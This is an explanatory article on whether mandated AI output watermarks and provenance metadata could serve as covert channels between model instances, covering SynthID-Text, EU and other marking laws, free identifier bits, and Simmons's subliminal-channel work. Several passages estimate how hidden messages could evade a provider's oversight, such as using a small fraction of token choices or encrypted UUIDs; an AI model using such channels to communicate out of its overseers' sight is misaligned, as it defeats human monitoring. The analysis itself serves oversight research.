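# Could required AI watermarks carry hidden messages between models?

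## How hidden marks in AI output work, and how hidden messages differ

European law now requires AI providers to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, marks text with a watermark, a signal in the wording that a detector can find but a reader does not notice. Could models, insiders or attackers also use this permitted signal to pass hidden information between instances, the separate running copies of a model?

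Whether required watermarks could carry hidden messages between models depends largely on which choices a watermark affects and who controls those choices. This section therefore starts with how a language model produces text.

### Tokens, the sampler and entropy

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short unit such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and separate software called the sampler picks one according to those probabilities. The model then repeats the calculation with the new token added to the text.

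Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Almost no text would continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. The choice between them matters little to the reader, and a random number determines which one is used.

The amount of information anyone can hide in a model's choice of token, whether as a watermark or a message, is limited by the choice's entropy, which is its average uncertainty in bits. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two has a 90% chance, the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits, and if one token is certain to come next, the entropy is zero.

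### How SynthID-Text leaves its mark

The watermark in Claude is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) and reported that Google was already using it on its Gemini models. Anthropic has not published its exact production settings (Every, *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained*, 2026), so outsiders can follow only the published version in detail.

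The watermark changes the sampler and leaves the model as it is. Before choosing each token, the sampler combines the last four tokens with a key, a secret value that fixes the watermark's pattern and that the detector will also need. A hash function scrambles them into a number called the seed. The same four tokens and key always give the same seed, but nobody can predict it without the key.

A set of scoring functions uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a string of scores, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Most of the DeepMind experiments used 30 functions. The scores look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them.

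The sampler then chooses a token by tournament. It draws a large pool of candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token appears many times and a very unlikely one almost never. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score under the first function advances, and ties are broken at random. The winners are paired again and compared under the second function, and this continues layer by layer until one token remains and is added to the text.

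Running a 30-layer tournament literally would require drawing 2³⁰ candidates, over a billion, for every token. Software can instead compute the tournament's effect on the probabilities directly. According to *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), each layer multiplies each token's probability by 1 + g − r, where g is the token's score in that layer and r is the total probability of all tokens that score 1.

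Detection is simpler and requires only the finished text and the key, not the model or the prompt. The detector recomputes the seed from each run of four tokens, finds the next token's scores, and then averages all the scores. Text marked with this key should average higher than text from a person or from a model with a different key, which should average about 0.5.

### One layer, worked through

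Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance, and the tournament has a single layer with two candidates. Half the time both candidates are the same token. Copies of a token share one score, so there is nothing to choose between, and the winner's score averages 0.5. The other half of the time the candidates differ. The winner then scores 1 unless both tokens happened to score 0, which occurs one time in four, so the average is 0.75. Put together:

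½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.625

Unmarked text would average 0.5. The whole watermark consists of that gap, repeated over many tokens.

For any set of probabilities, write C for the chance that two independent draws give the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. The winner's expected score is then 0.5 × C + 0.75 × (1 − C), or 0.75 − 0.25 × C. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, both arrive at this formula. A few cases show how it behaves:

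| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (bits) | C | Winner's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, certain | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.545 |
| 50%, 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 1.65 | 0.365 | 0.659 |
| Four tokens at 25% each | 2 | 0.25 | 0.688 |

(The uneven four-way split is the example that Omidi and colleagues use: mango, lychee, papaya and durian, as ways to finish a sentence about a favorite tropical fruit.)

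The most important row is the top one, where only one token is possible. Every candidate in the pool is that token, so every match is a tie between copies, the winner's score is a coin flip, and the token carries no mark. Anthropic's examples are the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which has to be "Mathematica", and the number after "2 + 2 =". Code holds less of the mark than ordinary prose because much of its text has to be exact.

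The published method works from probabilities alone, with no step that assesses how much a word matters, though Anthropic's description of the watermark as using "low-stakes choices" might suggest otherwise. An even choice between "yes" and "no" would therefore carry as much of the mark as one between "overcast" and "grey".

Entropy also varies with the model and its settings. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to have lower entropy when choosing the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. All else equal, a better model leaves less room per token for a watermark or anything else hidden in the same choices.

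### Adding layers

Extra layers add evidence, but each adds less than the one before. In the example of the even choice, the two tokens get different first-layer scores half the time, and the higher-scoring token's chance then rises to 75%. The second layer starts from that split, so its expected score falls to about 0.594. If the scores tie, the split stays even and the expected score stays at 0.625. The second layer therefore averages about 0.609. Chen and colleagues prove in general that, averaged over keys, neither the entropy nor the expected score can rise from one layer to the next.

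Omidi and colleagues show that when the detector takes a plain average, adding layers improves detection up to a point and then worsens it, because once no entropy is left, further layers add only noise. They also show that a more elaborate detector, which weighs the evidence by its probability under each hypothesis, avoids this decline but needs more computation.

The key fixes the tournament's scores, but candidates are still drawn at random and ties are broken at random, so *TextSeal* (2026) classes SynthID-Text as non-deterministic. Anthropic's lay description of the key and the preceding words as "settling" the next word is therefore slightly too strong for the published method, although 30 layers usually leave little randomness in a choice between two evenly matched tokens.

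### What "distortion-free" promises

Averaged over keys, the tilt towards high-scoring tokens doesn't change how likely the model is to write each token. In the one-layer example, there are four equally likely combinations of scores for the two tokens. In two of them the tokens tie and "overcast" keeps its 50% probability. In another it rises to 75%, and in the last it falls to 25%, so the average is exactly 50%. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates DeepMind's theorem that this holds for any starting probabilities and any number of layers, provided that each match has two competitors. Researchers call a watermark with this property distortion-free. Matches with more competitors give a stronger signal but shift the average.

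But a provider runs its service with one particular key. That key fixes the chance of "overcast" after the same four tokens at 75%, 50% or 25% every time. The promise of no distortion therefore holds on average over all the keys the provider might have used, but not for each key. A stricter version covers a whole response instead of one token, and DeepMind's sampler achieves it by leaving out the watermark wherever a run of preceding tokens repeats. Even then, Dathathri and colleagues report some loss of variety between responses.

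### What the published tests found

In the largest test of quality, Google served nearly 20 million Gemini responses to live users, some watermarked and some not. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. These tests measured reader satisfaction, so they don't rule out detecting the watermark through statistical analysis.

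Omidi and colleagues cite DeepMind's test of watermark detection on 400-token answers from Gemma-7B, a small open model. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 85% of the marked ones, compared with 73% for the best earlier method.

Chen and colleagues tested shorter texts and a stricter limit of one false alarm in a thousand. On Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, SynthID-Text detected 75.1% of marked texts at 150 tokens and 93.8% at 250. On Mistral-7B the figures were 73.1% and 91.9%.

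Length matters this much because the average varies less by chance in longer texts. With a single layer and 100 tokens, Omidi and colleagues' formula puts the cut-off for 1% false alarms at about 0.616. A watermarked text in which every token was a choice between two equally likely options would have an expected average of 0.625, so it would pass that cut-off only a little more than half the time. At 400 tokens and 30 layers, the cut-off drops to about 0.511. The watermark is faint and becomes reliable through repetition, so a single sentence will rarely show it.

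### Marks with a payload, and marks outside the text

All of these methods test only whether the mark is present. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes the tournament as embedding a zero-bit watermark, meaning one with no payload. A payload is any information a mark carries beyond its presence. Anthropic likewise states that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, the organization or the chat.

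A multi-bit watermark carries a payload, such as a model version or an account number. Turning a zero-bit watermark into a multi-bit one doesn't take a large change. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes a multi-bit version of SynthID-Text in which each token has a separate score for each bit of the payload. The detector averages the scores for each bit and rounds the result to 0 or 1. The signal is fainter than in the zero-bit original, and detection was best at around 100 layers, compared with the about 30 that the original normally uses.

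Signed metadata is a note attached to a file and protected by a digital signature. When Claude makes an image file, Anthropic attaches a note recording that Claude made or processed it. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use, and any compatible tool can read it. It doesn't change the picture itself. A text watermark, by contrast, is in the choice of words, so it remains when someone copies and pastes the text.

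### The prisoners and the warden

The technology blogger Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, called Claude's mark "a form of steganography". This is a fair description of the technique. According to the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), steganography with language models works much like watermarking them. But "steganography" normally refers more specifically to hiding a message so that an observer cannot tell there is one.

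The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the standard example of hidden communication in 1983, and Anderson retells it in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. Every letter between them passes through the warden, Willy, who will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted, so they have to hide their plan inside letters that look innocent. Anderson adds an assumption from cryptography that Willy knows how they hide messages, and that their safety depends only on a secret key.

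Simmons's practical concern was arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to worry that the other would use its equipment to hide forbidden information inside the permitted signal. Simmons used the term "subliminal channel" for a covert channel (a means of communication that the system was not meant to allow) inside a signature or authentication code with an open, legitimate purpose. Some digital signatures require the signer to choose random bits. The signer can use those bits to carry a message, which a recipient with the right secret can recover. A watermark is also a permitted signal that draws on random choices, so Simmons's problem is relevant to watermarks too.

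### Where the two part

Alice chooses the hidden message, and she writes a new one whenever she has something to tell Bob. A zero-bit watermark carries no message, while the provider chooses the payload of a multi-bit watermark. The model has no control over the pattern in either case, because the tournament runs in the sampler, after the model has supplied its probabilities.

Hidden messages and watermarks differ in who holds the key. Alice and Bob share a secret that Willy, the warden, lacks. With a watermark, the provider holds the key and also acts as the warden by overseeing the model, so the warden can read the signal. Anderson showed, however, that the prisoners don't need to have met beforehand to agree on a secret. Alice can encrypt her message with Bob's public key and hide the result in her letter, and only Bob will be able to make sense of it.

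The two differ most plainly in secrecy. A provider publicly announces its watermark, whereas Alice's scheme fails as soon as Willy suspects a message, even if he can't read it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) measures the security of such a scheme by the statistical distance between ordinary texts and texts with a message inside. The prisoners are safer when this distance is smaller.

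Outsiders without the key can sometimes tell that a model is watermarking its output, because a fixed key tilts the same choice in the same direction every time. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) tested for this bias by sending many similar queries to Gemma-7B with SynthID-Text switched on, and clearly detected the watermark. The same approach found no watermark in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which is consistent with Google's account of where it had deployed SynthID-Text. A person without the key still can't tell whether a particular passage is watermarked.

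A provider needs its mark to survive at least light editing, because people edit what they paste. Secrecy comes first in steganography, and the survey lists robustness as important but optional in some work. How much robustness a hidden message needs depends on whether the warden is passive, and only reads the letters and raises the alarm, or active, and alters them. American postal censors altered letters in the Second World War. Anderson tells of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and got the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

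Watermarks also tolerate fewer false alarms than hidden messages do. A watermark detector that often flagged human writing would be useless, but Bob can accept false alarms if he knows which letters to decode. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses a steganographic scheme as a component of a watermark and requires the scheme to withstand changes, but sets no limit on how often it may "find" a message in ordinary text. The paper also notes that many existing watermarks are built, explicitly or implicitly, on this kind of steganography. Hidden messages could in turn borrow a robust watermark's design, which would give them some of its resistance to an active warden.

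## What the law requires the hidden signal to carry

A required mark can hold a message only where its writer can choose between values. If a law requires the company's name, every file from that company has the same entry, and a different one would stand out as a mistake. If it requires the time of creation, an auditor can check the entry against the server's records. But if it requires a serial number that only has to be unique, whoever assigns the numbers can choose ones that encode a message.

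A value is fixed if it is the same in every output of a system, computable if someone with the content and the provider's records and keys can work out what it should be, and free if the software that writes the mark may pick from many acceptable values. European law requires very few free values, and none in plain text. California and China require an identifier for each file, and the provider usually chooses it.

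### The European duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It doesn't list any data fields the mark must contain. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The article exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, along with some law enforcement uses.

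The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The grace period for providers of systems already on the market expired on December 2, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which providers and content the article covers. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The technical requirements are in Bontcheva, Bechmann, Pedreschi and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in final form on June 10.

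Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance another way, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. In practice, the Code therefore serves as the list of requirements even for companies that haven't signed it. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the section for providers.

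### What goes into each layer

For images, audio, video and text inside a file, such as a PDF or a Word document, the Code requires two layers of marking: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The drafters explain that no single technique yet meets all four of the article's requirements. Metadata can hold precise information but is easily lost, while a watermark is harder to remove. One layer is enough when the system is built into a physical product and its output stays inside that product.

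The signed metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. It must also have a digital signature and, if the system has access to a clock, a time stamp. The Code requires nothing else in the metadata.

The required information leaves little room for a hidden message. Whether AI generated a picture or altered an existing one is a matter of fact, and deliberately misreporting it would send at most one bit per file. The correct time stamp can be computed, but only as precisely as anyone can check it, and the Code doesn't set a precision. If the stamp is precise to the millisecond but the server's records are reliable only to the second, 1,000 different values would pass, and the choice among them could hide log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

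The signature is harder to classify because the Code doesn't specify a signature algorithm. Simmons found his subliminal channel in signatures for which the signer picks random bits, but some modern schemes, such as Ed25519, derive the whole signature from the content and the private key. Only someone who holds the private key can compute such a signature.

Beyond the required minimum, the Code encourages providers to add the AI system's name, the company's name and the time of creation. They may also include the model's identifier and version number. For altered content, the Code also encourages recording the type of operation, such as removing an object. All of these values are fixed or can be computed. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers need not record a full history of where content came from and how it changed.

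The Code asks providers to leave privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information out of this richer metadata unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks to insert it. Any that they include must comply with data protection law, and the Code encourages providers to put it in a separate part of the metadata. The European Commission's guidelines similarly state that marking focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose.

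These limits protect people's privacy and restrict covert messages only incidentally. A random-looking number that nobody can link to a person may comply with data protection law and still hold a message. Text inserted at a user's request can say anything, but it is openly visible.

The watermark layer is required to carry even less. The Code requires a watermark that people can't perceive, that is hard to separate from the content and that a detector can find. It doesn't require a payload, so a zero-bit watermark is enough. A provider may add a payload, but its detector's results must then include the additional information. This would reveal an openly declared payload, but an encrypted one would appear only as meaningless digits.

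### Plain text and the 200-token threshold

Text in a chat window or on a website has no file to hold metadata. The Code calls this free-form text and requires only the watermark. The obligation starts at about 200 tokens, because the drafters judged this the shortest text that current methods can mark with "at least a basic level of reliability". They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

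The threshold fits the tests by Chen and colleagues, in which SynthID-Text was much easier to detect at 250 tokens than at 150.

So for text, the medium in which language models mostly communicate, the watermark that European law requires has no fields. Anyone who wanted to send a message through it would have to alter the watermark's pattern or the choice of words.

Providers may also choose to keep a searchable log of their outputs, or of condensed "fingerprints" of them, but the log can't replace the marks and adds nothing to the content.

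### What changed after the March draft

An earlier draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, would have required much more. The metadata would have had to include directions to the provider's detector and an identifier that the other layers could refer to. Images, audio and video would also have needed an additional watermark that anyone could read. This public watermark would have indicated whose detector to use and carried an identifier for the metadata.

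The identifier in the picture itself was meant to lead back to the file's metadata, which often gets lost when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file. But every file would also have carried a value that the provider could choose, in a place designed to survive copying. The draft included the caveat that the public watermark couldn't provide any security guarantees.

The final Code drops the identifier from the required metadata. The public watermark is now optional, a change that Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes as a softening. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, and they can choose how:

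- a standard way of sending queries to the right detector
- a "signpost", which is a publicly readable mark in the content that shows which detector to use
- a detector that several providers share
- another solution that works comparably well

A signpost needs only 7 bits to identify the provider, since 7 bits can distinguish 128 providers and the Commission's list currently has 95 signatories in the provider section. Those bits would be the same in every file from one provider. The final text does not forbid a provider from adding an identifier for each file, but it no longer requires one, as the March draft did.

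### Text that one agent sends another

The question of covert messages between models is mostly about text that one AI agent sends to another, which the European duty largely doesn't cover. Article 50(2) exists to help people recognize AI content, so the European Commission excludes output that passes only between machines and that software processes automatically "without any exposure to humans". It gives communication between agents as an example.

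Several other kinds of output that agents exchange are also outside the scope:

- intermediate steps such as a model's chain of thought
- actions such as a web request
- source code, including comments that form an integral part of it
- structured data formats such as JSON configuration
- very short outputs, such as single words or labels

The exclusion depends on who sees the text. If an agent writes a report, an email or a web page for people, the provider must mark it, even if another agent also reads it. The law would therefore cover public posts that two instances used to communicate. The guidelines don't settle whether the exclusion still applies if agents exchange messages automatically and an employee later reads the log. A strict reading of "any exposure" would bring those messages back into scope. That would be odd, because the provider would have to mark them as a result of supervising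 its agents.

The exclusion matters less in practice, because a provider may find it simpler to mark everything. Anthropic commits in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to watermarking all text that its supported models generate, in every product and worldwide. This includes its programming interface and its coding tool, Claude Code, which developers use to build and run agents. Because Anthropic applies the watermark at the level of the model, messages between two instances of Claude should also have it, even though the law doesn't require it there.

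### What providers have built

Anthropic now lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark is also present when customers use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control the randomness of token sampling.

Anthropic leaves any payload out of its text watermark and promises that its file credentials contain no identifying information. That promise covers privacy, but it doesn't rule out free values. Anthropic's credentials follow the C2PA standard, which IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata. The C2PA specification gives each signed record a label containing a UUID, a long number meant to be unique. A random UUID identifies no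 user, but it is a free value. European law doesn't require the UUID, but providers include it when they follow the C2PA standard to comply.

OpenAI has concentrated on media other than text. According to OpenAI, images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API carry both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, the company reports that it is extending these measures to audio and working on other media, including text. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* also described OpenAI's watermarking as focused on images and audio.

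According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to watermark text after almost 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a text watermark.

Google was using SynthID-Text in Gemini by 2024, well before the law applied. It also uses SynthID watermarks for images, audio and video, and in November 2025 it began adding C2PA metadata to images from its Nano Banana Pro model. Two of the largest providers therefore use the same watermarking technology and metadata standard for images.

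### California, China and India

California's law covers fewer types of media than Europe's but is stricter about what the mark must contain. The legislature passed the *California AI Transparency Act* as SB 942 and later amended it through AB 853. The amendment moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, so the law took effect on the same day as the European duty.

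The act requires large AI providers to put a "latent disclosure" in images, video and audio. "Latent" means that the disclosure is present but not easy to perceive. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, it must convey:

- the provider's name
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier

Text is not on the list of media, although the act's definition of generative AI includes systems that produce it.

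The provider's name and the system's name and version are fixed, and the time can be computed. The identifier only has to be unique, so the provider can choose it. The act also allows a provider to convey the information through a link to a permanent website. A link to one file's details has to differ from the links in all other files, so the web address serves as the identifier, and the provider can still choose it.

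From January 1, 2027, California will also require large online platforms to check the content they distribute for provenance data and tell users what they find. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer a latent disclosure with the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date, according to Orrick's (2025) summary. A file may then pass through several systems that read or write marks.

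China's older rules, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content and the accompanying mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on September 1, 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks in the content itself but don't require them. A message that one agent sends another as bare text has no file metadata, so it can't carry the hidden label.

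The Chinese standard also prescribes the label's format, with one entry each for the AI label, the producer and the producer's reference number. Platforms that distribute the content add their own name and reference number. Two reserved entries are for data the producer and the distributor can use to protect the label's integrity. An outsider who doesn't know a company's method can't tell what a reserved entry should contain. Of the four sets of rules, China's therefore leave the most room for values that only the company that wrote them can explain.

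India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective February 20. The amendment covers audio and visual content that looks real, but not plain text. Services that create such content must label it visibly and embed permanent metadata or another technical record of its origin, as far as technically feasible. The record must include a unique identifier for the "computer resource" that created or altered the content.

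That wording can be read two ways. If the identifier only has to point to the service, the same number could appear in every file, so it would be fixed. A service could also comply by using a new number for each file, in which case the number would be free.

### How much a unique identifier can hold

None of these laws sets a format for the identifier. A common choice in software is the UUID, which is 128 bits long. In version 4, the random kind, 4 bits give the version and 2 give the variant of the format. The software fills the rest at random:

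128 − 4 − 2 = 122 free bits

The 122 bits in each identifier allow about 5 × 10³⁶ different values. A letter takes about 4.7 bits, so one identifier could spell out a 25-letter message. Over 1,000 images, the identifiers would hold 122,000 bits, or about 15 kilobytes, enough for some 2,500 words of ordinary English. If the sender encrypted the message first, the identifiers would look as random as ordinary ones to anyone without the key.

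Uniqueness doesn't require any of this freedom. A provider could number its files 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each number would be unique, and an auditor with the records would know which one came next. But a plain counter reveals how many files the provider produces.

Other UUID versions fall between these extremes. Version 7 begins with a 48-bit time stamp, which leaves 74 bits to choose. Version 5 computes the value from a name and a fixed rule, so anyone with the same inputs can check it. If the law or the provider's own policy specified those inputs, none of the 122 bits would be free to choose. A writer who can vary the inputs regains some choice, but has to search for an input that produces the desired value.

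The provider's software normally assigns the identifier after a model generates an image, so the model doesn't choose it. The free bits are therefore mainly useful to an insider or attacker who controls that software, or to an agent with access to it.

### The required values compared

The table leaves out optional entries, apart from the signpost and China's reserved entries. The European rows follow the final Code.

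| Law | Medium | Required value | Fixed, computable or free |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Free-form text of about 200 tokens or more | Watermark, no payload | Fixed |
| EU, Article 50(2) | Images, audio, video, text in files | Watermark, no payload | Fixed |
| | | Metadata: AI-generated or manipulated | Computable |
| | | Metadata: time stamp | Computable, up to the precision of the records |
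| | | Metadata: digital signature | Computable with the private key, or partly free, depending on the scheme |
| | | Signpost to a detector (one of four options, from February 2027) | Fixed |
| California, SB 942 as amended | Images, video, audio | Provider's name; system's name and version | Fixed |
| | | Time and date | Computable |
| | | Unique identifier | Free, unless the provider follows a checkable rule |
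| China, labeling measures and GB 45438-2025 | Files with text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes | AI label | Computable |
| | | Provider's name or code | Fixed |
| | | Reference number | Free, unless the provider follows a checkable rule |
| | | Reserved entries (optional content) | Free to anyone who doesn't know the company's method |
| India, 2026 amendment | Realistic audio and visual content | Unique identifier for the computer resource | Fixed if there is one per service, free if there is one per file |

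## The case that a required signal can be turned to other uses

Gustavus Simmons, who posed the prisoners' problem, also made the best argument that someone could misuse a required mark. Messages often include redundant information, which adds nothing to their content but has an open purpose, such as proving who sent them or correcting transmission errors. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) warns that whenever a system adds such information, "it may be possible to subvert the purported function" and create a covert channel.

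Simmons was writing about signatures and authentication codes. Applying the principle to AI output also requires assuming that watermarks and signed metadata are redundant in the same sense, an assumption Simmons did not make. It seems right, at least for watermarks, because the mark gives a reader no extra information and is there only for a detector. But "may be possible" is a weak conclusion. Its significance depends on how much choice the mark leaves and who makes that choice. In the case that led Simmons to the principle, the side with the most reason to abuse the choice was the one making it.

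### Counting missiles without finding them

In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. According to Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), giant trucks would move 100 missiles around the field at random, and observers would not be able to tell whether a truck was loaded. A Soviet first strike would then have to destroy all 1,000 silos, which planners thought impractical. The press called the plan the "missile shell game".

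Sensors would provide the count. In a 2018 ScienceBlogs post, the cryptology blogger Klaus Schmeh describes a sealed unit at each silo that would destroy itself if anyone tampered with it. Each unit would contain a sensor to detect a missile, a transmitter, and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. The Soviets could query every unit, and more than 100 answers of "missile" would mean that the Americans had cheated.

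Each answer would pass through an American monitoring facility on its way to Moscow, so the Soviets needed proof that nobody there had changed "missile" to "no missile". They wanted a signature that they could verify and the Americans couldn't forge. The Americans needed to know that each report contained only that one bit, so the Soviets couldn't encrypt the reports and keep the key to themselves.

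In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) calls the solution "message authentication without secrecy". The sender encrypts each message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching decryption key can read it but can't produce a new one. The host country, here the United States, gets the decryption key in advance. It decrypts every message and passes it on only if the contents are what it expected.

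By decrypting a message, the host can check its words but not whether the sender could have encrypted them differently. Suppose the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key correctly decrypts messages encrypted with either one. The sender uses the first key to signal a 0 and the second to signal a 1. A receiver who knows both keys can encrypt the message with each and see which result matches the one that arrived. Simmons writes that the host would be convinced that "nothing was hidden in the message which, technically speaking, is true."

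Ten bits are enough to give each of 1,000 silos its own number, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. According to Simmons, the earliest hidden channels carried only a couple of bits per message. At two bits each, five messages from a silo would have been enough to identify it.

According to Schmeh, every expert who reviewed the plan before it reached Sandia, the weapons laboratory where Simmons worked, had approved it. The National Security Agency, which had helped design the system, accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, so nobody found out whether the agency was right. Simmons attributed the decision not to use it to its cost rather than the flaw. Anderson writes that a later missile treaty relied on sampling, in which the Soviets could, for example, name 20 silos and the Americans would uncap them for Soviet satellites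 to inspect.

After nearly two decades of work on the forgery problem, Simmons announced a complete solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). The solution chains two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge data undetectably unless all the parties collude.

### What remains unclear

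The public account of the missile case is incomplete. Schmeh couldn't tell from Simmons's history how the original attack worked. Simmons wrote it about 20 years afterwards, and some of its illustrations came from old notes that Simmons no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers suggested that the mistake was letting the Soviets choose their own encryption algorithm, since they could then have picked one in which several encryption keys share a decryption key. This fits the two-key example above, but Simmons offered that example as a simple illustration, not as the Soviet module's design.

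The setting is uncertain too. Another reader doubted that the SALT II arms treaty required any cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wonders whether Simmons confused the Minuteman with the MX Peacekeeper. In Schmeh's version, the module stored a serial number for its launch site, but only the Americans knew which number belonged to which site. A leaked number would have revealed the module's position only if the Soviets could match it to a silo, and neither Schmeh nor Anderson explains how they would have done that.

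The account of the missile case has gaps partly because the treaty work was classified when Simmons published the prisoners' problem. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) call the story of the two prisoners "a ruse" to get academics to pay attention to that work. The gaps make the case a poor guide to how such an attack would go in practice, but they don't affect the principle, because Simmons's mathematics can be checked without the history.

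### What a hidden message costs

In Simmons's first version, the sender gives up some protection against forgery to send the hidden message. In his example, the sender adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message before encrypting it. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a forger who picks one at random has a 2⁻¹⁶ chance of success. If the sender secretly uses two keys, each message has two acceptable encrypted forms, and the forger's chance doubles to 2⁻¹⁵.

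The same reasoning works for any number of bits. With r bits of authentication, a forger's chance is 2⁻ʳ. Hiding l bits requires 2ˡ acceptable forms of every message, which raises the chance to 2ˡ × 2⁻ʳ. Simmons describes this as reducing the authentication from r bits to r − l, with no effect on the open message. With r = 20:

| Hidden bits (l) | Authentication bits left (r − l) | Forger's chance |
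|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 8 | 12 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 in 16 |

Hiding 8 bits makes forgery 256 times easier. The host wouldn't notice the hidden bits by reading the messages, which are all still correct. Simmons showed that under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

A watermark that also carried a message would be less able to distinguish marked text from unmarked text. If someone sends 8 bits by choosing one of 256 watermark patterns for each text, and the detector accepts them all, it has 256 chances to flag a human text by mistake. With a false alarm rate of 1% per pattern, it would flag about 92% of human texts. To bring the overall rate back to 1%, each pattern's false alarm rate would have to be about one in 25,600.

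Using more patterns requires longer texts. In the simplest case from earlier, with one tournament layer and an even choice between two tokens at every step, half of the marked texts pass the 1% cut-off at about 87 tokens. With 256 patterns, reaching the same detection rate takes about 250 tokens, more than the 200 at which the European duty begins.

The sender could also keep a single pattern and use some of the token choices for a message. If 8 in every 20 choices carried an encrypted message, those tokens would score 0.5 on average, like unmarked text. The whole text's average excess over 0.5 would fall from 0.125 to 0.075, and the detector would need about 2.8 times as many tokens to reach the same confidence.

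Unlike the host in Simmons's example, a provider can measure this loss, because it knows which texts it marked. It can run its detector on those texts and check whether the scores are as high as they should be. The provider would quickly notice a message that took up 40% of the choices, but it might well miss one that took up 1%, because that would barely weaken the watermark.

### Signatures with room to spare

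The trade-off disappears in digital signatures that use random bits, because the same message has an enormous number of valid signatures. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature fits the message, but the check doesn't show how the signer picked the random bits. If those bits hold a second, encrypted message, they still look random.

Simmons counted the bits in a signature scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. A signed n-bit message takes up 3n bits in total. The message uses n of them, protection against forgery uses another n, and the remaining n serve neither purpose. A hidden message can use those remaining bits without weakening the signature, so it can be as long as the open message.

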